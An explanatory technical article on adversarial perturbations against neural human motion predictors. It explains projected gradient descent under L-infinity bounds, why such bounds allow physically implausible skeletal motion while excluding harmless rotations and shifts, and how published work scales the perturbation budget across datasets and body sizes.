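# Adversarial attacks on human motion predictors under physical constraints, and why norm bounds fail for skeletal pose data

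## Motion predictors, skeletal pose data and adversarial perturbations

A human motion predictor is a program that forecasts where a person's joints will be over the next second or so from a short record of the person's recent movement. Researchers build motion predictors for driverless cars, tracking people in video and robots that share a workspace with people. Nearly all current predictors are neural networks, and they share a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers. Someone who knows the network can compute a small change to its input, called an adversarial perturbation, that causes a large error in its output. For a motion predictor, the input is a moving skeleton, whose bones should keep their length and whose joints should move smoothly.

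### Pose sequences and the three test datasets

A motion predictor usually takes a pose sequence as input, not video. A pose sequence is a series of frames, each holding the 3D coordinates of a fixed set of joints (hips, knees, elbows and so on). It is stored as an array of $T$ frames by $J$ joints by 3 coordinates, so ten frames of a 22-joint skeleton contain 10 × 22 × 3 = 660 numbers. A separate list specifies which joints are connected, and the segment between two connected joints is a bone. The array format doesn't require bones to be rigid, so an array in which a forearm doubles in length from one frame to the next is still valid.

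Joint angles, the alternative to coordinates, fix the bone lengths by construction, which is why *Gaussian-Mixture Latent Flow for Stochastic 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) uses them. Coordinates are still more common, partly because Mao, Liu and colleagues found in *Learning Trajectory Dependencies for Human Motion Prediction* (2019) that two very different sets of angles can describe the same pose, so a large error in angles need not mean that any joint is in the wrong place. Their model also forecast positions better when trained directly on coordinates, with an average error of 61.3 mm at 400 milliseconds, compared with 65.0 mm when trained on angles.

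Motion predictors are usually tested on three datasets of recorded movement. Human3.6M shows seven actors performing 15 everyday actions such as walking, eating and phoning. Researchers keep 22 of its 32 joints and halve the frame rate from 50 to 25 frames a second. CMU-Mocap has eight kinds of action, with more sport than Human3.6M, including basketball, soccer and jumping. Researchers keep 25 of its 38 joints. 3DPW (3D Poses in the Wild) has more than 51,000 frames from indoor and outdoor scenes at 30 frames a second, and researchers use 23 joints. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested their attack on all three datasets in *Physics-constrained Attack against Convolution-based Human Motion Prediction*.

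When preparing Human3.6M and CMU-Mocap, researchers remove the body's overall rotation and translation, so a person who crossed the room in the recording walks on the spot in the data. The standard error metrics therefore measure how well a model forecasts the limbs relative to the body and leave out where the person is going.

### What a predictor takes in and how researchers score it

Motion predictors commonly take 10 frames as input and forecast the next 25. At 25 frames a second, that is 400 milliseconds of observed movement and a one-second forecast. Some models forecast only 10 frames, and some take 50 frames, or two seconds, as input. 3DPW has a higher frame rate, so a one-second forecast on it is 30 frames long.

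The standard score is the mean per joint position error, or MPJPE: the average straight-line distance between where the model puts each joint and where the joint really went. For a single forecast frame $t$,

$$\text{MPJPE}(t) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \lVert \hat{s}_{t,j} - s_{t,j} \rVert_2$$

where $s_{t,j}$ is the true position of joint $j$ and $\hat{s}_{t,j}$ the forecast one. Take a skeleton of three joints. The forecast misses the wrist by 30 mm sideways and 40 mm upwards, which makes a distance of 50 mm; it misses the elbow by 10 mm and gets the shoulder exactly right. The MPJPE is (50 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 20 mm. An average of 20 mm can thus hide a wrist that is 50 mm out.

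Papers use the formula in two ways. Duan and colleagues give the error at particular moments, such as 80 or 400 milliseconds ahead. Medina and Loh, in *Fooling Neural Networks for Motion Forecasting via Adversarial Attacks* (2024), also average it over all forecast frames when they measure the effect of an attack. The choice changes the result considerably. For the model siMLPe, Medina and Loh found an error of 58.4 mm at 400 milliseconds, 112.0 mm at one second, and 67.5 mm on average over the whole second.

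### The kinds of model under attack

The attacks described later target a handful of designs.

LTD (Mao et al., 2019) represents each coordinate's path over time as a sum of cosine waves, using a discrete cosine transform (DCT). This suits smooth movement because a few slow waves capture most of it. A graph convolutional network then mixes features across all the joints, using connection strengths that it learns in training instead of taking them from anatomy.

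*TrajectoryNet* (2019) introduced TrajectoryCNN, which uses plain convolution. It slides small filters over the joints and frames of the pose sequence, as an image network slides them over pixels.

*History Repeats Itself* (Mao, Liu and Salzmann, 2020) introduces HRI, which is based on the observation that people repeat their movements. HRI compares the latest stretch of motion with every earlier stretch in the record and uses attention to give similar ones more weight. It then passes the weighted blend, including the motion that followed each stretch, to a graph network of the LTD type.

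The remaining two are multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks built from layers in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. siMLPe, introduced in *Back to MLP* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2022), applies such layers to DCT-coded coordinates. MotionMixer takes as input each joint's displacement from one frame to the next, whereas the other models start from positions. Medina and Loh also attacked two graph networks, STS-GCN and PGBIG, and MMA, which combines several HRI models at the level of the whole body, its parts and single joints.

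Guo and colleagues' comparison on Human3.6M includes two trivial baselines against which to judge the other models' errors in millimetres. One repeats the last observed pose for the whole forecast, and the other is a single fully connected layer.

| Model | Error at 80 ms (mm) | at 400 ms | at 1000 ms | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last pose | 23.8 | 88.2 | 136.6 | 0 |
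| One layer | 14.0 | 81.5 | 130.0 | 0.003 |
| LTD (10 frames in) | 11.2 | 58.9 | 114.0 | 2.55 |
| HRI | 10.4 | 58.3 | 112.1 | 3.24 |
| siMLPe | 9.6 | 57.3 | 109.4 | 0.14 |

A good model's predictions are more accurate than assuming the person will freeze, by about 31 mm at 400 milliseconds and about 27 mm at one second. An attack that adds 30 mm of error at either time removes most or all of that advantage. These figures are averages, and the error varies widely by action. At one second, siMLPe is off by 55.7 mm for walking and 168.7 mm for posing.

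Absolute errors are hard to compare across papers. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Motion Prediction via Continual Prior Compensation*, give siMLPe an error of 62.6 mm at 400 milliseconds, 5 mm more than Guo and colleagues did. Medina and Loh attribute the gaps between their own figures and the published ones to differences in strategy and in the frames each paper evaluates. Sample sizes also differ, with Guo and colleagues testing 256 sequences per action and Duan and colleagues testing eight. The safe comparison is between one model's clean and attacked errors within the same paper.

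### Predictors in 2025 and 2026

The models in the table are old for machine learning but still in use. Tang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, tested a new training method on LTD, MotionMixer, siMLPe and PGBIG. The method lowered PGBIG's error at 400 milliseconds from 58.5 to 56.6 mm, so accuracy on Human3.6M now improves in small steps.

Much of the newer work is on stochastic predictors, which output several possible futures instead of one. Tian, Zheng and Liang (2025), in *PrediFlow*, argue that a single forecast may misrepresent a worker taking apart a used product, since the next movement depends on what the worker finds inside. Many stochastic predictors are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a forecast in steps. According to Liu and Gao (2025), in *HumanCM*, earlier diffusion predictors need 10 to 100 steps, which is slow for a robot that must react; HumanCM needs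 one. PrediFlow uses a one-step diffusion model that runs in about 0.01 seconds, then corrects its forecasts with a second network that also takes the robot's recent motion as input. Liu, Lin and Cui (2026), in *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, also use the robot's movement, reasoning that people adjust to the robot beside them. Other predictors, such as *EgoHMP* (2026), use the surroundings. EgoHMP first determines the person's overall path from a predicted intention, then generates the detailed movement.

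Forecasting human motion could let robots work closer to people. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, describe current certifiable safety methods as highly conservative. Some stop the robot whenever anybody enters a zone around it. Others assume that the person can move at up to 2 metres a second in any direction, so a hand would be treated as possibly anywhere within 80 cm of its present position after 400 milliseconds. A forecast with a typical error of 6 cm would let the robot keep working much closer to the person, although an average error does not bound the worst case. Liu, Lin and Cui add that more accurate forecasts can reduce the time a robot spends waiting and replanning.

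### Adversarial perturbations and their size

Write $X$ for the observed pose sequence and $\delta$ for an array of the same shape that holds the changes. The predictor then receives $X' = X + \delta$. For the perturbation to count as adversarial, an attacker must have computed $\delta$ to make the output wrong. It must also be small, and "small" needs a measure. The usual ones are the Lp norms, of which two matter here:

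$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm combines the sizes of all the changes, while the L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change. A norm bound requires the norm to be at most a chosen number, epsilon ($\varepsilon$).

The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same two perturbations differently. Shifting all 660 coordinates of the ten-frame sequence by 10 mm each gives an L-infinity norm of 10 mm and an L2 norm of about 257 mm. Moving only one coordinate of one wrist by 200 mm in a single frame gives 200 mm in both norms. This sudden twitch is therefore smaller than the first perturbation in the L2 norm, but twenty times larger in the L-infinity norm. Attacks on motion predictors mostly use the L-infinity bound. It caps each coordinate separately, so under a 10 mm bound a joint can move up to 17.3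 mm by shifting along all three axes at once.

The standard way to search for the most harmful perturbation inside such a bound is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It is a loop:

1. Add a random perturbation within the bound to the clean sequence.
2. Run the predictor on the result and compute the error $L$ of its forecast against the true future.
3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient of $L$, which shows for every input coordinate whether raising it would raise or lower the error.
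4. Move every coordinate by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the error.
5. Set any coordinate that has strayed more than epsilon from its clean value back to the limit, and return to step 2.

In symbols, with $f$ for the predictor and $Y$ for the true future, each round computes

$$X' \leftarrow \text{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\big\{X' + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{X'} L(f(X'), Y)\big)\big\}$$

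Duan and colleagues run 50 rounds with a step of one tenth of epsilon. A coordinate that starts at its clean value can reach the limit in 10 rounds, which leaves 40 for changes of direction. Medina and Loh run 10 rounds of a closely related method, the iterated fast gradient sign method. Its single-round version, FGSM, takes one step of size epsilon.

Step 3 requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and has to infer from many trials which changes do harm. Both teams worked with white-box access. Medina and Loh chose it as the simpler and stronger starting point, and they found no earlier black-box attack on graph models that output many continuous values. Where no official model was public, Duan and colleagues trained a copy themselves.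 These results show how badly a model can fail inside the bound, but not how easily an outsider could cause the failure.

### Why a forecast is a different target from a label

Most research on adversarial attacks concerns classifiers. The classifier most similar to a motion predictor is an action recogniser, which takes a pose sequence and outputs a label such as "walking". An attack on it succeeds if the label changes, so researchers can report the share of sequences on which it succeeded. Some attack methods depend on these labels. DeepFool, for instance, looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the boundary between two labels.

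An attacker can push a forecast away from the true future, as far as the bound allows. Because a forecast has no label to flip or decision boundary to cross, Medina and Loh had to rework DeepFool before they could apply it. Success is therefore a matter of degree. If the clean error is 58 mm, a rise to 65 mm and a rise to 200 mm both count as successes. The error at which the forecast becomes useless depends on the application. A robot that keeps half a metre away can tolerate errors that would matter to one handing over a tool. The size of the rise also depends on epsilon and the number of rounds, so a percentage increase means little without them.

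The loop also requires $Y$, the movement the person went on to make, which is available in a recorded dataset. An attacker interfering with a live system would have to substitute something else, such as the model's own forecast from the clean input, because the movement has not happened yet.

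## Why a norm bound does not keep a pose sequence natural

Projected gradient descent only keeps each coordinate within epsilon of its recorded value. Motion is natural if a real body could perform it and it looks that way to an observer. This depends on relations between coordinates: how far apart two connected joints are, and how a joint's position changes from one frame to the next. Duan and colleagues derive requirements for natural motion from physics. Bones are nearly rigid, so their lengths should stay the same. By Newton's second law, a joint's acceleration is proportional to the force on it, and they assume that forces in the body do not jump, so velocity and acceleration should change smoothly. The assumption is rough, because a heel striking the floor meets a sudden force, but it is reasonable for a hand moving through the air.

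No Lp norm can capture such relations, because it depends only on the absolute values of the entries of $\delta$, not on their signs or their places in the array. Shuffling the entries or flipping half of the signs leaves the norm unchanged. A perturbation that moves the whole body 3 mm to the left in every frame therefore has the same norm as one that moves each joint 3 mm to the left and 3 mm to the right in alternate frames. An observer might attribute the steady shift to a slightly misplaced camera, whereas the alternating shift makes the body tremble.

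### A 3 mm bound at 25 frames a second

The smallest L-infinity bound that Duan and colleagues used on Human3.6M was about 3 mm. With a 3 mm bound, a joint that uses the full allowance on all three axes moves $3\sqrt{3} \approx 5.2$ mm. In a single pose of a person 1.7 metres tall, this is 0.3% of the person's height and hard to see. But if an attack shifts the joint 5.2 mm one way in one frame and 5.2 mm the opposite way in the next, the joint's step between the two frames is wrong by 10.4 mm. At 25 frames a second, that is a velocity error of 260 mm/s. If the shifts keep alternating, a hand resting on a table appears to move at 26 cm/s and to reverse direction at every frame.

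The perturbation distorts acceleration even more. Acceleration is usually estimated from three successive positions as $s_{t+1} - 2s_t + s_{t-1}$, and *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Liu, Akhtar and Mian, 2019) uses the same estimate. Shifts of +5.2, −5.2 and +5.2 mm add 5.2 + 10.4 + 5.2 = 20.8 mm per frame squared. At 25 frames per second, multiplying by 25² gives about 13 m/s², a third more than the acceleration due to gravity. A hand that swings smoothly back and forth over 40 cm once a second peaks at about 7.9 m/s², even though it moves about forty times as far as the tremor would move it.

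The same reasoning gives a general rule. The difference between two successive shifts can be at most twice as long as the longest shift, and taking differences again can at most double the result again. After $n$ rounds, for a frame rate of $F$,

$$\lVert \Delta^n \delta_{t} \rVert_2 \cdot F^n \;\le\; 2^n F^n \sqrt{3}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\delta_t$ is the shift of one joint in frame $t$ and $\Delta^n$ stands for taking differences $n$ times. A shift that reverses at every frame reaches this ceiling exactly. The table gives the ceilings for a 3 mm bound, both at 25 frames a second and at the 50 at which Human3.6M was recorded.

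| Quantity | Rounds of differencing | Ceiling at 25 frames/s | Ceiling at 50 frames/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 5.2 mm | 5.2 mm |
| Velocity | 1 | 0.26 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Acceleration | 2 | 13 m/s² | 52 m/s² |
| Jerk (rate of change of acceleration) | 3 | 650 m/s³ | 5,200 m/s³ |

Doubling the frame rate quadruples the acceleration that the same bound permits, so a bound in millimetres does not determine the maximum acceleration a perturbation can add unless the frame rate is also known.

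These are ceilings, and many perturbations within the bound stay far below them. A constant offset of 5.2 mm adds no velocity or acceleration. A steady drift from one limit to the opposite one over ten frames adds 29 mm/s of velocity and no acceleration during the drift. But plain PGD does not favour smooth perturbations, because it picks the direction for each coordinate in each frame from the sign of that coordinate's gradient. When Duan and colleagues ran it at about this bound, the average change in acceleration was between a quarter and a half of the ceiling, depending on the model. *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in attacks on action recognisers, where small deviations in location can produce large differences in acceleration, most often as severe jitter.

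### Bones that stretch and shrink

A bone has two ends, and the bound lets both of them move. If the joints at the ends of a bone shift by $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$, its length changes by at most

$$\lVert \delta_a - \delta_b \rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{3}\,\varepsilon,$$

which is 10.4 mm for the 3 mm bound. For a forearm of 250 mm that is about 4%. For a bone of 50 mm, such as a short segment in the hand or the spine, it is 21%. If the short bone shrinks as far as it can in one frame and stretches as far as it can in the next, it goes from 39.6 to 60.4 mm in a twenty-fifth of a second, and ends up half as long again as it started.

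How much a bone can stretch also depends on its direction relative to the coordinate axes, which has nothing to do with anatomy. Only a bone that lies along the diagonal between the three axes can stretch by the full 10.4 mm. A forearm that points straight along one axis can lengthen by at most about 6.1 mm. A perturbation with the same norm can also turn the forearm by 2.4 degrees while changing its length by only 0.2 mm, if the two ends each move 5.2 mm in opposite directions at right angles to the bone.

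A turn like that can be unnatural too. If the elbow is already straight, another 2.4 degrees bends it backwards. Liu and colleagues say that unnaturally bent limbs and self-intersecting bodies would raise suspicion even when the bones keep their length and the joints move smoothly. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a natural pose as one that respects both bone lengths and joint limits, and counts a motion as natural when all its poses are. That definition is too loose on its own, because shuffling the frames of a natural motion would not violate it. Diao and colleagues handle the movement between poses separately, by keeping accelerations close to those of the original.

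They also found that moving the spine joints made the figure look worse than moving other joints by the same amount, and did less to fool the recogniser. When Wang and colleagues limited only the size of the joint shifts, the clearest flaw was also in the spine, which bent into a zigzag. The spine's row of short bones would explain this, since shifting a joint by a few millimetres turns a short bone through a wide angle. A bound that allows every joint the same shift does not account for bone length.

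How easily a stretched bone reveals an attack depends on how the motion was recorded. Researchers compute the coordinates in Human3.6M and CMU-Mocap from joint angles on a skeleton of fixed size, so bone lengths are constant in the clean data and checking them would expose even a small change. Depth cameras and video give noisier skeletons. Wang and colleagues point out that bone lengths in their original data vary from frame to frame because of tracking errors, and they excluded two datasets from their viewing tests because the unperturbed motion already jittered. In such data, a change of a few millimetres may go unnoticed. According to Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, as recognition systems take in cleaner skeletons, the people who supervise those systems can more easily spot noise that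 an attack has added.

### Harmless changes that a bound forbids

Besides being too loose, the bound is too strict, because many changes that leave a motion natural exceed it many times over.

Moving the whole body 100 mm to one side in every frame changes no bone length, joint angle, velocity or acceleration, but the L-infinity norm of the shift is 100 mm, 33 times the bound in the example. Turning the body about a vertical axis is just as harmless, because the result is the same person facing another way. A joint at a distance $r$ from the axis moves $2r\sin(\theta/2)$ when the body turns through an angle $\theta$. For an outstretched hand 700 mm from the axis, a turn of 0.35 degrees is enough to exceed a 3 mm bound. A quarter turn moves the hand by 990 mm and changes at least one of its coordinates by 700 mm or more.

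A small change in timing can also exceed the bound. If a person makes the same gesture one frame later, a hand moving at 1 m/s is 40 mm from its position in the same frame of the original, which is 13 times the bound. Every pose in the delayed sequence is still one that the person really adopted.

Medina and Loh tested how motion predictors cope with changes of this kind. Alongside their gradient-based attacks, they transformed whole input sequences from Human3.6M without using gradients and measured the average error over the 25 forecast frames. They rotated the body about the vertical axis by 0 to 360 degrees, shifted it along a horizontal axis by −0.2 to 0.2 (they give no unit), and scaled it along one axis at a time by factors from 0.7 to 1.3. A predictor that handled a rotated or shifted body properly would give its usual forecast, rotated or shifted by the same amount.

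Most of the models did not. Medina and Loh conclude that most are sensitive to simple rotations and translations, even though these leave the distances between joints unchanged. STS-GCN, one of the graph networks, was the most sensitive. MotionMixer held up best, and under shifts its error was almost flat. Shifts have so little effect because MotionMixer works from displacements, in which an offset $c$ common to both frames cancels:

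$$(s_{t+1} + c) - (s_t + c) = s_{t+1} - s_t.$$

The network receives the same numbers wherever the person stands. Rotating the body changes those numbers, because the displacements turn with it, but Medina and Loh found that rotation also had little effect on MotionMixer.

The scaling test stretches the body along a single axis, which, unlike rotation and translation, changes the lengths of its bones. At a vertical factor of 1.3, a 250 mm forearm measures 325 mm when it hangs down and 250 mm when it is level, so it changes length as the arm swings, which no real forearm does. Scaling all three axes equally would give a larger person with rigid bones. Medina and Loh found that errors did not grow at the same rate in all models and that the forecasts were not correctly scaled. They add that the scale factor itself affects the error measure, which makes these errors harder to interpret than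 those for rotation and translation.

Medina and Loh say that all of these inputs can be considered out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. This is hardly surprising for rotation and translation, since researchers remove both when they prepare Human3.6M, so the prepared data contains nobody facing the other way. The tests are therefore better evidence of narrow training data than of an adversarial weakness. Moving each body to a standard position and orientation before forecasting would undo both changes. An attacker could still search for the most harmful rotation instead of trying them all, and Medina and Loh plan to use gradients to do this. The tests do show that a predictor can go wrong on entirely natural motion that a norm bound of a few millimetres would exclude.

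### How few coordinates are free

Natural motion is rare among the possible arrays of joint coordinates, partly because bones have fixed lengths. A skeleton of 22 joints has 66 coordinates in each frame. If the joints form a tree, with each joint except the root attached to one parent, there are 21 bones. Each rigid bone imposes one equation, that the distance between its two ends is fixed, which leaves 66 − 21 = 45 degrees of freedom, or values that can vary independently. These can be taken as three coordinates for the root joint and two angles for the direction of each bone. Fixing the body's overall position and orientation removes six more.

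The poses with correct bone lengths form a curved 45-dimensional surface inside a 66-dimensional space. An L-infinity bound is a 66-dimensional box around one point on that surface, and almost all of the box lies off the surface. For very small changes, 21 of the 66 dimensions alter bone lengths, so a perturbation in a random direction has, on average, 21/66 or about a third of its squared L2 norm in stretching and compressing bones. Joint limits and smoothness over time exclude more of the box. Chang and colleagues make the same point about whole motions, which they describe as sparsely distributed, so a sequence close to a natural one will often not be natural itself.

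Wang and colleagues call this low redundancy. They write that a skeletal motion usually has fewer than 100 degrees of freedom, while images have thousands, so an attacker can alter some pixels without much visible distortion. However, this compares one frame of a skeleton with a whole image. A predictor that takes in 50 frames of 22 joints receives 3,300 numbers, slightly more than the 3,072 in a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The two differ in how tightly their numbers depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike but don't have to be, so a photograph can contain an odd pixel. In a skeleton, one odd coordinate gives a bone the wrong length, and if the error lasts a single frame, it also gives the joint an impossible acceleration.

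Changing very few pixels can hide a perturbation in an image, but Wang and colleagues argue that in a skeleton, a change confined to one joint or one frame causes jitter or breaks bone lengths and is very obvious. Diao and colleagues add that coordinated changes to all joints and poses can be harder to notice even when they are relatively large. Both papers conclude that size alone is not a reliable measure of how noticeable a perturbation to skeletal motion is. Viewers in Wang and colleagues' tests preferred perturbations that were larger but consistent with the dynamics of the motion.

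### The same fault in images

Norm bounds are open to criticism even for images, where they originated. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a norm bound is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity, because some images that look like the original fall outside the bound and some images inside it look different.

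Work on small image rotations and translations had already shown that two inputs can look alike without being close in norm. Sharif and colleagues slightly moved 32 by 32 pixel pictures of a dog and a horse, and a network then classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck. The pictures look almost the same to people, yet at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a body likewise changes its joint coordinates while the pose stays natural. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) also points out that image models hardened against L-infinity perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and translations.

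To show that the bound is also insufficient, Sharif and colleagues ran online studies with 399 participants, who chose one of ten labels for each picture. One group saw original pictures, another saw versions altered to fool a neural network while still looking right to people, and a third saw versions at a similar distance from the originals but altered to mislead people as well. They ran the experiment for L2, L-infinity and L0, which counts the changed entries.

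| Norm | Pictures | Size of the change | Correct labels, originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Handwritten digits | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | Small photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | Small photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In each row, people can see completely different things in two pictures that are about equally far from the original. The digits are the most extreme case, where changing between 4% and 5% of the pixels could leave a digit as legible as before or reduce the share of correct answers to 3%.

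Sharif and colleagues note that their studies establish what a bound permits but do not show that the adversarial images in earlier papers were visibly altered, since other features of an attack may keep its results inconspicuous. The same caution applies to the ceilings for joints and bones. The case against norm bounds is stronger for skeletons, though, because an attacker has to search for an image that fools people, whereas most changes to a natural pose immediately stretch bones.

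A smaller bound might make it impossible to fool people, but it might also leave no adversarial examples to find. For a skeleton recorded at 25 frames a second, epsilon would have to be no more than 0.23 mm to keep the added acceleration below 1 m/s². A bound that tight would prevent visible shaking, but it would also exclude every smooth, rigid shift of more than a quarter of a millimetre, including shifts too small for anyone to notice. It could therefore make a predictor look safer than it is.

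### Why researchers keep the bound

Researchers in this field still use norm bounds for good practical reasons. An attacker can enforce an L-infinity bound with a single clipping operation after each step. Two attacks on the same model and data with the same epsilon have the same limit on perturbation size, so a reader can compare their effects directly. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, an overview of research on adversarial examples, Goodfellow (2018) calls norms convenient to implement and to study mathematically, but adds that some are better than others for "propagating labels".

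A norm bound also helps keep the scoring of an attack fair. An attack on a classifier counts as a success only if the original label is still correct for the altered input, and keeping the alteration small is one way to ensure that. A motion predictor has no labels, but researchers score the attacked forecast against the movement the person went on to make, which is fair only if the altered input still describes nearly the same motion. If an attacker could change a reach for a cup into a wave, a forecast of more waving would count as a large error even though it fits the altered input. Limits on bone lengths and accelerations would not prevent this, because a wave is a natural motion, but a limit on how far each joint may move from its original position does.

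The two attacks that introduced physical constraints for graph-based action recognisers and for motion predictors both keep the norm bound for this kind of role. Liu and colleagues limit the shift of each joint in the L-infinity norm and add separate conditions on bone length, acceleration and plausible posture. Duan and colleagues clip to an L-infinity bound after every step and penalise unnatural changes within it. Wang and colleagues argue that a hard clipping threshold is not the best strategy, because somebody has to tune it by hand for each kind of data and because larger perturbations can be acceptable if they respect the dynamics. They instead penalise the size of the joint shifts, together with changes in acceleration and bone length.

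Adding requirements while keeping the norm bound fixes only one of the bound's two faults. The extra requirements can rule out the shaking joints and the stretching forearm inside the 3 mm box, but the person who has turned by half a degree is still outside it. Sharif and colleagues point out that adding conditions to an unnecessary one cannot make it necessary. An attack built this way can be natural, but a predictor that withstands it may still fail on natural motion outside the box.

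## Setting the size of a perturbation across datasets and body scales

The same epsilon, the bound on a perturbation's norm, cannot be used for every dataset because the datasets store lengths in different units. Human3.6M and CMU-Mocap store joint coordinates in millimetres, while 3DPW uses metres. An epsilon of 3 therefore lets a wrist move 3 mm along each axis in the first two datasets and 3 metres in 3DPW. Reducing epsilon to 0.003 gives a sensible limit of 3 mm in 3DPW but only 0.003 mm in Human3.6M.

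The difference in units isn't visible in published results, because papers convert their errors to millimetres whatever units the data uses. *MotionMixer* (Bouazizi, Holzbock and colleagues, 2022) reports position errors in millimetres on all its datasets. But its released code for AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture recordings, multiplies each error by 1,000 first, because the coordinates are in metres. An attack changes those coordinates directly, so the size of a perturbation on AMASS has to be set in metres.

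Converting units is easy, but bodies also differ in size. A 3 mm bound can stretch a bone by 10.4 mm, which is about 4% of an adult's forearm but 6.5% of a child's 160 mm forearm. Attacks on road traffic predictors can more easily use an absolute length, because lanes and cars vary little in width. *STEP* (2025), a benchmarking platform for such predictors, limits trajectory displacement in metres, and one of its settings is 0.5 m.

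### The scale function

Duan and colleagues make epsilon a fraction of the skeleton's size. Their scale function measures how far the input extends along each of the three axes and takes the smallest of the three extents:

$$S(X) = \min_{a\in\{x,y,z\}}\Big(\max_{t,j} X_{t,j,a} - \min_{t,j} X_{t,j,a}\Big)$$

Here $X_{t,j,a}$ is the coordinate of joint $j$ in frame $t$ along axis $a$. The attack's bound is $\varepsilon\, S(X)$ and its step size is $\alpha\, S(X)$. If the joints span 1,600 mm in height, 450 mm in width and 330 mm in depth, then $S(X)$ is 330 mm, the smallest of the three, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 lets each coordinate move by up to 3.3 mm.

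The step size has to scale with the bound. A step of 0.33 suits a bound of 3.3, but it is 110 times a bound of 0.003, so clipping would leave every coordinate at one limit or the other after each step.

The table gives the average scale in each dataset and the fixed bound that corresponds to an epsilon of 0.01.

| Dataset | Average scale | Fixed bound at 1% | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human3.6M | 329.5 | 3 | mm |
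| CMU-Mocap | 403.0 | 4 | mm |
| 3DPW | 0.3 | 0.003 | m |

Duan and colleagues swap these units, giving metres for the first two datasets and millimetres for 3DPW. This must be an error, because a person cannot measure 329.5 metres or 0.3 mm across at the narrowest.

Sliding the whole body sideways leaves $S$ unchanged, because the largest and smallest coordinates move together. Multiplying every coordinate by a constant multiplies $S$ by the same constant, so changing units doesn't affect the size of the perturbation relative to the body. For the same reason, a child's forearm can stretch by the same percentage as an adult's in the same pose.

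It does not adjust for frame rate, however. The same shift in millimetres can add 1.44 times as much acceleration at 3DPW's 30 frames per second as at Human3.6M's 25.

### Does adapting the bound change the attack?

Duan and colleagues compared the scale function with the fixed bounds by attacking LTD, the graph network that works on cosine-coded coordinates. On Human3.6M, LTD's error at one second was 212.6 mm with the scale function, 0.6% higher than the 211.3 mm with the fixed bound. On CMU-Mocap it was 180.4 mm with the scale function, about 2% lower than the 184.5 mm with the fixed bound.

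The scale function does not make the attack noticeably stronger or weaker on average, which is expected because the fixed bounds came from the average scales. Most of the adjustment between datasets is the conversion from millimetres to metres, a factor of a thousand. Once all three datasets are in the same unit, their average scales range only from about 300 to 403 mm, and a single bound of 3 or 4 mm would be reasonable for any of them.

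The main argument for the scale function is convenience, since an attacker can run it on a new dataset without first working out the unit or tuning a bound by hand. The comparison also uses averages, which could stay the same while the bound rises for some sequences and falls for others.

### How pose and batch affect the bound

For an individual sequence, the scale depends heavily on what the person is doing. If someone stands with arms at their sides, their joints might span 450 mm from side to side and 200 mm from heel to toe. The smallest extent is then 200 mm, and the bound is 2 mm. If the person reaches forward with one arm, the front-to-back extent grows to perhaps 700 mm, the side-to-side extent becomes the smallest, and the bound rises to 4.5 mm, even though the body is the same size. Reaching further forward or raising the arm overhead doesn't increase the bound again, because it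 depends only on the smallest extent.

Walking across the room does not inflate the bound, because Mao and colleagues remove the body's overall movement and rotation before passing the coordinates to LTD. If they kept the rotation, turning the standing person by 45 degrees could raise the smallest extent from 200 mm to as much as 460 mm.

Vigorous motion therefore tends to get a larger perturbation budget. Duan and colleagues justify this by arguing that people notice a given change less easily in a large movement than in a slight one. That is plausible for the moving limb, but the bound applies equally to all joints. When a seated person swings an arm, the feet on the floor may also shake more, even though the arm's movement doesn't make a shaking foot harder to see. A separate scale for each joint, based on how far that joint moves, would fit the argument better.

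The scale also depends on the batch, the group of sequences processed together, because Duan and colleagues compute one scale for the whole batch. Adding a sequence can widen the extents but never narrow them, so one person doing star jumps can raise the bound for everyone else in the batch. Because the same sequence may get a different bound in another batch, epsilon alone is not enough to reproduce the size of the perturbation. An attacker on a live system would probably handle one person at a time, which removes the dependence on other sequences but tends to give smaller bounds than a large batch would.

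As an alternative, *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025), which studies vehicles, suggests setting a bound at some quantile of the values in the data and raising it only for samples that already exceed it. Applying this to joints would give ordinary sequences the same bound whatever the person's pose, and a larger one only to unusually energetic sequences.

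### Scaling by height

Medina and Loh also make epsilon relative, for a slightly different reason. They took their attacks from work on images, where pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, but pose coordinates can be much larger. So they multiply epsilon by the input's extent along the vertical axis.

Height is a steadier measure than the narrowest side. It barely changes when a person walks, reaches forward or turns around, although it drops when they sit and drops much more when they lie down. Unlike Duan and colleagues' minimum, it requires the program to know which axis is vertical.

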